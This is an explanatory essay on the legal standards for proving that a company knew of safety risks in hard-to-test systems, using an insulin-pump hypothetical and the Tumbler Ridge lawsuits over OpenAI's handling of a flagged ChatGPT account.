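# How courts and regulators judge whether a company ignored known safety risks in systems that are hard to test

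## What has to be proved, and why testing may not settle it

Most product safety disputes raise two questions: how dangerous was the product, and what did the company know about the danger? Engineers can often answer the first by testing. For example, they can load a ladder until it breaks and compare that load with a person's weight. No test that simple exists for an AI chatbot, a social media feed or driver-assistance software, and a submersible or aircraft of new design may carry passengers before anyone understands how it fails. When tests leave the danger uncertain, lawyers and investigators focus more on what the company knew, and look for evidence in its messages, test records, complaint files and testimony.

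### The ladder of fault

Suppose a company sells an insulin pump whose software reads a glucose sensor and sets the dose. One engineer suspects that the software sometimes misreads the sensor and gives too much insulin. Then a patient collapses. In American law, what the patient must prove about the company depends on the claim, and the possible claims can be ranked by how much blame they place on the company.

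Strict liability, which is liability without fault, is the lowest standard. The patient must prove that the pump was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. If the pump left the factory with a cracked part, what the company knew hardly matters. But if the complaint is about the design or the warnings, courts in many states consider which risks the maker could have foreseen, so its knowledge becomes relevant.

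Negligence is failure to take the care a reasonable company would take. In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), Jaeger writes that a plaintiff generally has to show an injury, a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. Breach concerns the company's conduct, so the pump maker can be negligent even if nobody there suspected a risk, provided that a reasonable company would have checked.

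Many legal duties fall on a company that "knew or should have known" of a danger. "Should have known" refers to constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to someone because reasonable care would have revealed the fact. If many reports of overdoses sat unread in a customer-service inbox, a court may treat the company as knowing their contents. Constructive knowledge overlaps heavily with negligence, and is more a way of attributing knowledge to the company than a separate degree of blame.

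Recklessness means going ahead despite a serious and unjustified risk. Courts differ on whether the company must have been aware of that risk. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a criminal case about threatening messages, the U.S. Supreme Court said that recklessness is most commonly defined as consciously disregarding the risk. A federal appeals court wrote in *Slade v. Board of School Directors* that the criminal meaning includes awareness, but that in civil cases at common law an obvious risk is enough. Rapp argues in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that the term has lacked a precise interpretation for two hundred years. If the pump maker's managers read the engineer's memo and shipped the pump anyway, the patient has an argument under either definition. If they never opened the memo, the patient must rely on the broader definition and show that the danger was plain to anyone in their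 position.

The risk must also be large. The Restatement (Second) of Torts is a summary of American injury law by the judges, professors and lawyers of the American Law Institute. Its definition of recklessness, which appears in Justia's copy of California's jury instruction *CACI No. 3113*, requires a risk "substantially greater than that which is necessary to make his conduct negligent". So a claim about the managers' state of mind also depends partly on how dangerous the pump was.

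Actual knowledge is awareness that a person really had, and it matters what they were aware of. Managers may know that an engineer has reported a fault, that the fault is real, or that it will injure patients, and proving one of these does not prove the next. In *Counterman* the Court described knowledge of a result as awareness that the result is practically certain to follow. The pump maker's managers have a report and a suspicion, which fits recklessness better than knowledge.

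The timing of the belief also matters. *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023) concerned pharmacies accused of overbilling government health programmes. The Supreme Court held that liability under the False Claims Act, a fraud statute, depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim. A company that thought its claims were false could not escape liability by arguing that someone else might have honestly misread the billing rule. The statute also covers "deliberate ignorance", a form of wilful blindness in which someone avoids confirming what they believe is probably true. The ruling interprets one statute, but similar reasoning would apply to a claim that the pump maker acted recklessly. An expert's later opinion that the code looked sound would not settle what managers thought on the day of release.

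Proof of a more culpable mental state generally also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Third Draft of Report 2* makes this explicit for crimes, so that proof of knowledge also satisfies a requirement of recklessness. There is a separate dispute over whether facts known by different employees can be combined and treated as the company's knowledge, under the doctrine of collective knowledge.

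### Who brings the case, and how sure they must be

The same pump could lead to four kinds of proceeding.

| Proceeding | Who brings it | Possible result | Usual standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury suit | The injured person or their family | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages | More likely than not; often clear and convincing for punitive damages |
| Consumer-protection suit | A state, usually through its attorney general | Civil penalties, refunds, an order to change the product or its marketing | Usually more likely than not |
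| Regulatory investigation | An agency with power over the product | Recall, fine, restrictions on sale, or no action | No trial standard to open one; varies for formal penalties |
| Criminal case | A prosecutor | Fine, or prison for individuals | Beyond a reasonable doubt |

A state can bring a consumer-protection suit even if no patient was injured. It typically argues that the company misled buyers or treated them unfairly, for instance by advertising that the pump never gives an overdose while complaints were arriving. A regulator can open an investigation based on a suspicion and may order a remedy without deciding whether anyone was to blame.

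The default standard of proof in American civil cases is "more likely than not", which lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that this standard lets both sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion". The stricter "clear and convincing" standard requires evidence that makes the fact highly probable. The Court said it has required more than the default when a statute or the Constitution demands it, and in uncommon cases that ordinarily involve drastic government action against an individual, such as taking away citizenship.

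State law often sets the higher standard for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter especially blameworthy conduct. Ordinary negligence is generally not enough, and plaintiffs commonly have to show conscious disregard of others' safety or something worse. In California, according to the law firm Shouse Law, a plaintiff can prove recklessness by a preponderance of the evidence but needs clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages. If an email leaves jurors thinking it somewhat more likely than not that the pump maker's managers knew of the overdoses, that can be enough for compensation but too weak for punitive damages.

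The workers in *E.M.D. Sales* wanted their employer to face a heavier burden of proof, partly because employers control much of the evidence. The justices unanimously refused, noting that employers have the same advantage in discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies. A patient suing the pump maker faces a similar imbalance and should not expect it to change the standard.

The patient does have discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Direct evidence of a state of mind is usually absent, as the Court remarked in *Counterman*, so plaintiffs infer it from who received a warning, when, and what they did next. Discovery can only uncover evidence that exists, such as the memo about the sensor, so it cannot supply the results of a test that nobody ran.

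The stages and outcomes of these proceedings also carry different weight. A complaint contains allegations, and a judge who lets it proceed has usually assumed they are true without deciding whether they are. A jury's verdict is a finding, though the trial judge or an appeal court may set it aside. A settlement usually brings payment without a finding or admission.

### What makes a system hard to evaluate

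A product is a hard-to-evaluate system if the tests available when decisions are made about it cannot reliably show how often or in what ways it could fail dangerously. The pump could meet this definition for several reasons.

Dosing software may fail too rarely for testing to catch the fault. If it gives a dangerous dose once in ten million doses, a trial of ten thousand will almost certainly miss the problem, but a large enough population of patients will encounter it regularly. It may also be hard to understand how the software works. Engineers can trace a fixed rule line by line, but if the software learned its dosing from data, they may be unable to say why it chose a particular dose or which other readings would produce the same mistake.

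An update that improves one of the pump's functions can disturb another, so test results from last year's version may not hold for this year's. The danger also depends on the user. A dose that is safe for someone at a desk may be too large for someone halfway through a long run, and patients will wear the pump in conditions the testers never thought of. With chatbots, the danger depends even more on the user, because the user's own words shape what the product does.

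Tests can still show that a failure is possible, or rule out a very high failure rate. But they may not provide a figure for how likely the failure is, which an ordinary judgment of reasonable care seems to require.

### The missing number

The best-known attempt to put reasonable care into a formula came from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault because its attendant was ashore. The barge broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, struck a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions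 (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Judge Hand put no figures into his negligence formula. The harbour was crowded, crews were constantly moving barges, and the attendant had been gone for twenty-one hours with no good excuse. On those facts, he held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Now suppose the pump maker could add an independent cut-off that blocks any dose above a safe limit. The cut-off would cost $2 million, and we assume for simplicity that it would remove the danger completely. Without it, a bad software update could overdose many patients at once, causing a loss of $1 billion. The company can get the cost, B, from its budget and estimate the loss, L, from the number of patients. But its engineers can say only that P, the chance of such an event, is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

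Under the formula, leaving out the $2 million cut-off is negligent if P is above 1 in 500, the point at which the expected loss equals the cut-off's cost. If P is 1 in 100, for example, the expected loss is $10 million, five times that cost. If P is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only $100,000, and the formula does not require the cut-off. Testing has not shown whether P is above or below 1 in 500.

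When figures are available, a court can compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Jaeger describes a 1988 case in which a customer argued that its bank should have examined the signature on every cheque instead of a small random sample. The bank won because full checking would have cost about $125,000 more a year and caught few if any additional forgeries. Courts have no such figures for a disaster that has not yet happened.

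The legal test, though, is whether the danger was foreseeable at the time, and that can change while the product stays the same. *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302*, which Recreation Law reposted in 2020, gives the example of a New England city hit by a hurricane in 1938, after 130 years without one of similar force. Someone who builds there soon afterwards is not negligent for leaving out an expensive storm-proof design. If four more such hurricanes have struck the region by 1957, someone who builds that year without such a design may be negligent.

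This is why evidence of what the company believed about P matters. The company's own engineers have usually seen more of the system than anyone else, so an internal estimate of 1 in 100 is some evidence of the foreseeable risk, and may be the best that exists. The estimate also bears on blame, because managers who accepted it and skipped the cut-off look reckless in a way that managers who sincerely believed P was 1 in 10,000 do not.

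Belief about a risk is still an imperfect substitute for a measurement of it. The engineer may have been too pessimistic, or may have chosen a high figure to win an argument about the budget. A company that sincerely believed the risk was low can still be negligent if reasonable care would have shown it that the risk was higher.

### What juries do with the formula

Hand cautioned that the quantities are hard to estimate precisely, as Pandya notes in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*. Jurors also seldom hear of them. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, found a large gap between appellate opinions and standard jury instructions. The opinions typically treat negligence as a matter of costs and benefits, while the instructions typically tell jurors to apply the "reasonable person" standard without defining it.

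Jaeger's experiments suggest that lay people follow the formula only in part. Across five of them, 1,046 participants read short cases that stated B, P and L, then rated the defendant's negligence on an eight-point scale. In one, a cricket club run as a company had not put up netting, and a ball injured someone in the park next door. Jaeger varied the price of the netting ($4 or $14,400), the chance of a ball hitting someone within three years (1% or 40%) and the cost of the injury ($600 or $24,000). Only the probability made a statistically significant difference, with ratings averaging about 7.2 when it was high and 6.5 when it was low. When the defendant was an individual, the price of the netting also mattered. The price may have had no significant effect for the company by chance, as Jaeger acknowledges, or because people care less about what safety costs a business.

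In another experiment, Jaeger spelled out the arithmetic and told participants which choice it favoured, but the probability of harm still had a separate effect on their ratings. In four earlier experiments, Jaeger (2021) found that judgments of reasonableness consistently depended on information about how other people behave, and never on whether the precaution was worth its cost. The formula therefore explains why P is important better than it predicts how a jury will reach its verdict.

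Unlike jurors in a real trial, Jaeger's participants read vignettes, heard no rival experts and did not deliberate. Jaeger also gave them P as a fact, whereas a jury in the pump case would have to work it out from what the company measured, what its staff wrote down, and what its managers say they believed.

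## When staff warnings and automated flags become the company's knowledge

A company knows things only through its employees and records, so a court needs a rule about whose knowledge counts before it can establish what the company knew. At the insulin pump maker, one engineer suspected the sensor, and the managers may never have heard about it. Under some rules, the engineer's suspicion counts as the company's from the start, while under others it counts only if it reached someone senior.

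### Whose knowledge counts

The broadest American rule is *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), which makes an employer liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes it as one of two ways courts fitted companies into a criminal law designed for human beings. The other, senior-officer attribution, counts only the intent of high-level officials. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted *respondeat superior* for crimes in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), after a railroad's traffic managers had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments.

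American civil courts treat knowledge in much the same way. What an employee knows generally counts as the employer's knowledge if it matters to that employee's duties. The pump engineer worked on the sensor, so the company had notice of the suspicion even if the engineer told nobody. A canteen cook who overheard the engineer complaining would not give the company notice. An exception covers employees who act against their employer, so a bookkeeper's knowledge of their own thefts does not usually count as the company's.

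Some remedies require knowledge among a company's senior people. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages from a corporation must show that an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or ratified the wrongdoing, or knowingly employed an unfit person. An engineer's ignored memo could therefore be enough to support compensation but not punitive damages.

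English criminal law traditionally looked to a company's most senior people. In *Lennard's Carrying Co. v. Asiatic Petroleum* (1915), the House of Lords looked for the person who was the company's "directing mind and will". The best-known application of this test is *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass* (1971). A shop displayed a poster for cut-price washing powder after the cut-price packets had run out, and the store manager failed to notice. The Lords held that the manager was too junior to count as Tesco. He was therefore "another person" whom the company could blame for the mistake, and it escaped conviction.

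This approach favours large companies, because the people who handle a problem there rarely run the business. In *Serious Fraud Office v. Barclays* (2018), prosecutors had accused the bank's former chief executive, but the High Court refused to revive fraud charges against the bank because the board had not delegated full authority for the deals in question.

Parliament has since loosened the rule. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, if a senior manager commits certain economic offences, such as fraud or bribery, while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation is also guilty. "Senior manager" covers anyone with a significant role in decisions about the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, which could include the head of a large division. The change did not cover most safety offences. In 2025 the government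 introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which proposed extending the senior-manager rule to every offence.

### Adding up what different people know

Unlike these rules, the collective knowledge doctrine does not require that any one person knew. In its leading case, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and this bank did not report 31 of the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

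The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the conviction. It reasoned that companies divide tasks and information among their staff, and should not escape a duty because of how they do so. The prosecution still had to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully, but the court accepted that jurors could infer this from the bank's flagrant indifference to its obligations. The evidence also suggested that some individual employees knew the rules. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in a 1997 article that wilful blindness explains the case better than pooled knowledge does.

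The main objection is that combining what different employees innocently knew can attribute to the company a guilty state of mind that none of them had. Suppose a designer at the pump maker knows that the sensor reads too high in hot weather, but also knows that the software discards implausible readings. A programmer who believes the sensor is accurate removes that filter in an update. A sales clerk knows that thousands of the pumps are in Arizona. Together, these facts mean that patients in Arizona will get too much insulin this summer. But nobody at the company has connected them, so nobody has consciously disregarded the danger.

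Several courts have refused to hold a company liable by adding together what separate employees knew. In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010), a nursing-home resident died after she left through the front doors in a wheelchair and fell down the steps. An order for a device that would have stopped her had dropped off her treatment sheet, and different employees knew different parts of the story. Massachusetts's highest court held that prosecutors could not combine those parts to convict the company of manslaughter, because at least one employee had to be individually guilty. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a verdict because the trial judge had let jurors find fraudulent knowledge by pooling what separate employees knew. For securities fraud, the Fifth Circuit's *Southland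 Securities v. INSpire* (2004) directs courts to look at the state of mind of the officials who made or issued the misleading statement.

The doctrine is most defensible where the law requires awareness of plain facts, such as the size of a withdrawal, and weakest where the law requires a blameworthy attitude, such as intent to deceive. Plaintiffs seldom need it to prove negligence, since a company can be negligent even if nobody there knew of the danger.

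### Choosing not to find out

Wilful blindness requires a guilty mind. The US Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied nearly everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but did not tell the lawyer about the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and found no infringement.

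The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate actions to avoid learning that fact. Pentalpha met both parts of the test. It had bought its sample overseas, where fryers would not normally carry American patent markings, and its chief executive knew this. The justices could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to let the company deny knowledge later.

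The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it would have covered people who knew of a risk but took no active steps to stay ignorant. So a pump manager who never asks about the sensor may be careless but is not wilfully blind. A manager who thinks the engineer is probably right and, to avoid learning the details, orders the engineer not to put the findings in writing comes much closer to wilful blindness.

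It is hard to establish wilful blindness by combining what different employees knew. If an engineer strongly suspects a fault and a manager who has heard nothing about it fails to ask, neither has avoided confirming their own suspicion. A company can also avoid learning about a fault by declining to run a test, which raises separate problems of proof.

### The Tumbler Ridge suits

The lawsuits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, apply these rules to an automated warning. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier OpenAI had banned her from its chatbot, ChatGPT, without telling the police.

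OpenAI gave its fullest early account in a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) and *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describe the court filings that contain the plaintiffs' version. The two sides agree on the outline of events but disagree about what the company's staff concluded, who made the decision and whether a warning was due.

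| Event | OpenAI's account | Plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag, June 2025 | Its system detected the account | The system flagged "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Human review | Staff checked for policy violations and considered a police referral; the company found no credible and imminent planning that met its threshold | Two reviewers saw a credible threat of serious violence and recommended contacting Canadian authorities |
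| Decision not to tell police | Public-relations considerations played no part | Public-relations executives overruled the safety team |
| Account ban, June 2025 | It closed the account for breaking its usage policy | Leaders chose a ban instead of a warning |
| Second account | It found the account only after the shooter's name became public | It failed to act when she returned |
| Attack, February 2026 | It had no legal duty to warn | A warning could have prevented the deaths |

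Plaintiffs made the claim about public-relations executives in thirty complaints filed on 2 September 2026. According to Bond, they allege that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations and policy, overrode the recommendation, and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified the decision. One complaint makes this allegation "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but does not know it at first hand. Lehane is not a defendant.

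Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that politics or public relations had played any part. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon did not address whether reviewers had recommended a referral. Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier said it considered alerting the police but did not.

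Altman has apologised for the failure to alert police, and DW quotes him as saying "I am deeply sorry". Such an apology is not an admission that the company knew an attack was coming or had a legal duty to report the account.

### Where the cases stand

OpenAI faces 41 suits before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in the federal court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are victims' families, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the provincial government alleges both negligence and an unsafe product. In September OpenAI asked to move the litigation to British Columbia. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. Judge Corley is due to hear the motion on 17 December, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez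 que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all the suits. They argue that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games. Infobae reports that they also dispute whether ChatGPT is a "product", arguing that it is an online service that keeps changing. OpenAI also says that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that its use dropped from about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November 2025.

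A court considers whether a company had a duty to act before it considers what the company knew. American law does not generally require people to warn of violence by someone else, even if they foresee it, unless they have a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that made psychotherapists responsible for protecting people whom their patients threaten. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users. McIntyre reports OpenAI's reply that neither the company nor its chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist. If Judge Corley accepts that reply, the claim that OpenAI was negligent in not alerting the police could fail even if every allegation about the reviewers is true.

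On 3 December she ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs with narrow redactions (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI had wanted them sealed. The order concerns public access, not liability. As of 5 December 2026, no court had found that OpenAI knew of the planned attack, owed a duty to report it or caused the deaths.

A separate investigation may produce more documents. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI in September to hand over information about its policies and its dealings with the shooter, and OpenAI has challenged the order in the provincial Supreme Court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

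### What OpenAI could be said to have known

The automated flag alone would be a poor basis for finding that the company had actual knowledge, because attribution traditionally starts from what people know, not what software detects. If no one had read the flag, the plaintiffs would have had to rely on constructive knowledge, meaning that the company should have known of the risk.

People read messages from flagged accounts as part of their work for OpenAI, so under ordinary American rules the company knew whatever was in the messages they read. The plaintiffs therefore do not need to rely on collective knowledge. The logs should help show how alarming those messages were, but they cannot show which parts a reviewer opened or what the reviewer thought of them.

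The alleged recommendation would add the opinion that the user was dangerous. If the plaintiffs prove it was made, they will have shown that OpenAI had a warning from staff whose job was to assess threats. That would not prove OpenAI "knew" an attack was coming, because other employees may have read the same messages and disagreed in good faith. Attribution rules, which work well for facts, work badly when staff disagree. A court would probably have to ask who had the authority to decide and what that person believed.

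The September allegations matter here because they concern who made the decision and why. If a middle-ranking investigator decided that the threshold was not met, the plaintiffs can argue negligence but will find it harder to win punitive damages under California law. Their case is stronger if senior people knew of the warning, and an executive overruled the specialists to avoid bad publicity with the chief executive's approval. So far this is only an allegation, and the company has flatly denied it.

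Both sides can cite the ban, because it shows that OpenAI took the messages seriously enough to act on them but also that it had a lower standard for closing an account than for calling the police. That difference may be sensible, since a mistaken ban does far less harm than a mistaken police visit.

The second account is the weakest part of a case for actual knowledge. OpenAI says nobody there knew about it until after the attack. If so, combining what its employees knew would not show that the company knew. Wilful blindness looks just as weak on the public evidence. The plaintiffs would have to show that someone thought she had probably come back and took steps to avoid confirming it, but O'Leary writes that the company had a system for catching banned users who returned. That system's failure points to constructive knowledge at most, because perhaps a reasonable company would have built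 one that worked.

O'Leary's letter may also help the plaintiffs. It describes changes to the referral criteria "over the past several months", including one that allows for users who never state a target, means and time. Under the revised criteria, O'Leary writes, OpenAI would refer the account banned in June. The letter is dated 26 February, sixteen days after the attack, so at least some of the changes seem to have been made before the attack. If those included the changes that would have led to a referral, the plaintiffs can ask whether anyone rechecked the accounts banned under the old criteria. A federal evidence rule generally stops plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, but it does not cover improvements made before the injury.

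OpenAI may also argue that it could not see all of the shooter's planning. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (2026) reports that the FBI alleges James Bryant, a man in Washington State, spent months discussing tactics, locations and weapons with the shooter on Discord, a messaging platform. If the allegation is true, some of the most specific planning took place on another company's service.

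### How much a flag proves

In June, the flag was one of many, and its value as evidence depended on how many of the others were false. This is easy to overlook after the attack, when the flag looks like a warning about one future killer.

Even a detection system that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false flags when very few users are planning an attack. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning one. If its detection system flags 90% of the planners and 0.01% of everyone else, it will flag 90 planners and about 10,000 other people. Only about 0.9% of the flags will be correct.

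The system in this example misclassifies only about one user in ten thousand, but its flags are mostly false because planners are so rare. If there were 1,000 planners instead of 100, or if the false-alarm rate were ten times lower, about 8% of flags would be true. People write about violence in novels, in games and in anger. CityNews quotes Heidi Tworek, a professor at the University of British Columbia, on users who say they are "going to kill them" and mean it rhetorically. Tworek says concern about over-reporting is one reason platforms have no general duty to report harmful content to the police.

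If human reviewers read all 10,090 flagged accounts, correctly escalated 80% of the 90 real planners and wrongly escalated 1% of the others, they would escalate 72 planners and 100 innocent users. An escalated account would then have a 42% chance of belonging to a planner, so a reviewer's recommendation would be far stronger evidence than the flag that prompted it. But the reviewers would also have cleared 18 planners.

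The result depends heavily on the reviewers' skill. If they wrongly escalate 5% of innocent users instead of 1%, the chance falls from 42% to about 13%. A second reviewer's agreement adds strong evidence if the two make unrelated mistakes, but almost none if the same ambiguous sentence misleads both. The plaintiffs' claim that two OpenAI employees saw a credible threat is therefore hard to weigh without knowing whether they judged the account separately and how often reviewers' earlier recommendations had proved right. Discovery could provide some of this information, but the record will be incomplete because nobody can be sure which of the people who never attacked had been planning to.

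A company can fail to take reasonable care even when the probability of harm is low. Under Learned Hand's formula, a 1% chance of a mass killing is a large expected loss, which easily justifies a small precaution such as having someone read the messages. At half an hour each, reading 10,090 flagged accounts would take about 5,000 hours, less than a year's work for three people. Reporting all 10,090 to the police would be harder to justify, because it would expose about 10,000 innocent people to investigation and could make the 90 real cases harder to find. The hard decisions concern the accounts that reviewers escalate, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say the account in their case was one of them.

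### Putting a number on corporate knowledge

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure what a company could have known. The idea is that a fact buried in a paper archive is in practice unknown, while a fact that a company's software can retrieve in seconds is close to something the company has in mind. Knowledge then depends on how quickly the company can establish a fact and how reliable its method is. The score for a single method is

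score = 1 / (1 + T/R) × (1 − E),

where T is the expected search time, R is a reference time that suits the context, and E is the chance that the method gives a wrong result. The company's score for a fact is that of its best available method. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, Perrier would treat the company as knowing the fact.

The error rate, E, combines several failures. Suppose the pump maker has an AI tool that can search complaints for signs of overdosing. It misses the relevant records 10% of the time, and the check on what it finds goes wrong 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, the whole process works 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time, so E is 14.5%. If the search takes 6 minutes and the reference time is one hour, the first factor is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and the score is about 0.78. If the records were on paper and the search took 200 hours with the same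 error rate, the first factor would be 1/201 and the score about 0.004.

Perrier matches the score to the legal categories. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a sufficiently reliable search, and constructive knowledge if such a search was available but the company failed to run it. Wilful blindness involves deliberately avoiding a search that would have taken almost no effort and would almost certainly have given the answer. Recklessness includes relying on a method despite evidence that it performs badly. Perrier proposes this approach for courts and regulators, but it is not law anywhere. So far it has been tested only in a toy simulation with two imaginary firms and 62 invented documents.

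The proposal identifies useful information to request in discovery. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, for instance, the plaintiffs could ask how long it would have taken to search for new accounts linked to the banned one, and how often such searches matched the wrong person. With those answers, engineers could examine the claim that OpenAI should have found the second account.

The score is seriously flawed as a measure of knowledge, though, because it multiplies speed by reliability. An instant search that is wrong half the time scores 0.5, the same as a flawless search that takes an hour. A court would hardly treat the two as equally good grounds for knowledge.

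The base-rate problem causes more trouble. The detection system in the earlier example is wrong about only 0.01% of users, so if it works instantly, its score is about 0.9999. Yet a flagged user has less than a 1% chance of being a planner. Perrier recommends calibration, which means checking that results given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A well-calibrated system would give each flag a confidence of about 1%. But the formula doesn't include that confidence, so a company could get a nearly perfect score for "knowing" that a user is a planner when the user almost certainly isn't.

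One of Perrier's examples shows a related confusion. A medical device maker monitors whether its failure rate is below 0.05%, and one day a reliable analysis returns 0.1%. Perrier treats this as a low score, which shows that the claim of safety is false. But the formula contains only the speed and reliability of the method, and the method has not changed, so the score should still be high, but for the claim that the failure rate is not below 0.05%.

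The score also leaves out the work of deciding what to search for. Once a patient has collapsed in the heat, it takes minutes to search for complaints that mention hot weather. Before that, the pump maker would have had to pick this search out of thousands of others. Choosing the right search may be most of the work when a system is hard to evaluate, because some of the ways it can fail are unknown.

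Someone then has to choose the threshold and the reference time. With a reference time of an hour, the pump maker's six-minute search scores 0.78, so the company knew about the overdoses if the threshold is 0.75 but not if it is 0.80. The score falls to 0.53 if the reference time is ten minutes and rises to 0.85 if it is a day. Perrier suggests that regulatory guidance could supply thresholds and leaves testing them to later research. If no regulator has set the figures before the harm occurs, each side's expert will propose the ones that suit its case. The judge or jury will then have to decide how hard a reasonable company would have looked, as they already must under the law of constructive knowledge.

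## Internal messages, memos and research

Attribution rules determine whose knowledge counts as the company's, but jurors still need evidence of what those people knew. The best evidence is often in the company's own files. For the insulin pump maker, it would be the engineer's memo about the sensor.

### How a document reaches the jury

The patient's lawyers can obtain the memo in discovery, but the trial judge decides whether jurors see it. The company may object that the memo is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. The engineer was not under oath when writing that the sensor misreads, and nobody could cross-examine them at the time.

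In federal court, Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a plaintiff use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerned the employee's job and the employee made it while working there. Lawyers often call such statements admissions, although the writer may not have meant to admit anything. The rule covers an engineer's memo about a fault in a system the engineer worked on, even if the engineer had no permission to speak for the company and no first-hand knowledge of the fault. It does not cover an email about the same fault from an employee whose job had nothing to do with the system. New Mexico has a similar rule. California's is narrower, because the employee must have had authority to speak for the company on the subject, which usually means someone fairly senior.

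The lawyers could instead offer the memo only to prove notice, meaning that managers received a warning. The hearsay rule then does not apply, because it does not matter for this purpose whether the engineer was right. The judge may tell jurors to use the memo to decide what managers had heard, but not whether the sensor was faulty. That instruction is hard to follow, and the patient would still need other evidence of the fault.

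A judge can also exclude a document if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. This test favours admission, and a document is not unfairly prejudicial merely because it damages the company's case. If a memo contained a crude joke about diabetics, the judge might black out the joke and admit the rest.

Privilege can keep a document from the plaintiffs. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees outside senior management tell the company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice. The privilege protects the conversation but not the underlying facts, so a patient's lawyers could still ask an engineer under oath what a sensor did. Copying a lawyer into an engineering memo does not make it privileged.

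Privilege also does not protect advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud. In October 2025 a trial judge in Washington, D.C., applied this exception to communications in which lawyers for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, advised its researchers about findings on harm to teenagers. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any findings.

### How much a document proves

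The weight of a document depends on who wrote it, who received it, how specific it was, whether it came before the decision in dispute, and what the company did in response. Suppose the pump engineer tested 400 sensors, found that six read too high in hot weather, and sent the figures to the head of product a month before release, and the head of product replied that the launch date would not move. This exchange would come close to proving that a decision-maker consciously accepted a specific risk. If a sales trainee had joked in a group chat that the pump would kill someone, the message would prove very little, even if it turned out to be true.

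A company's response to an internal warning is often the hardest part of the record to interpret. If a memo reported a possible fault to the head of product, who then ordered a second test that found none, the memo would be evidence of care. If the files contain no reply, the head of product may have ignored the warning, dealt with it in a meeting or never opened the email.

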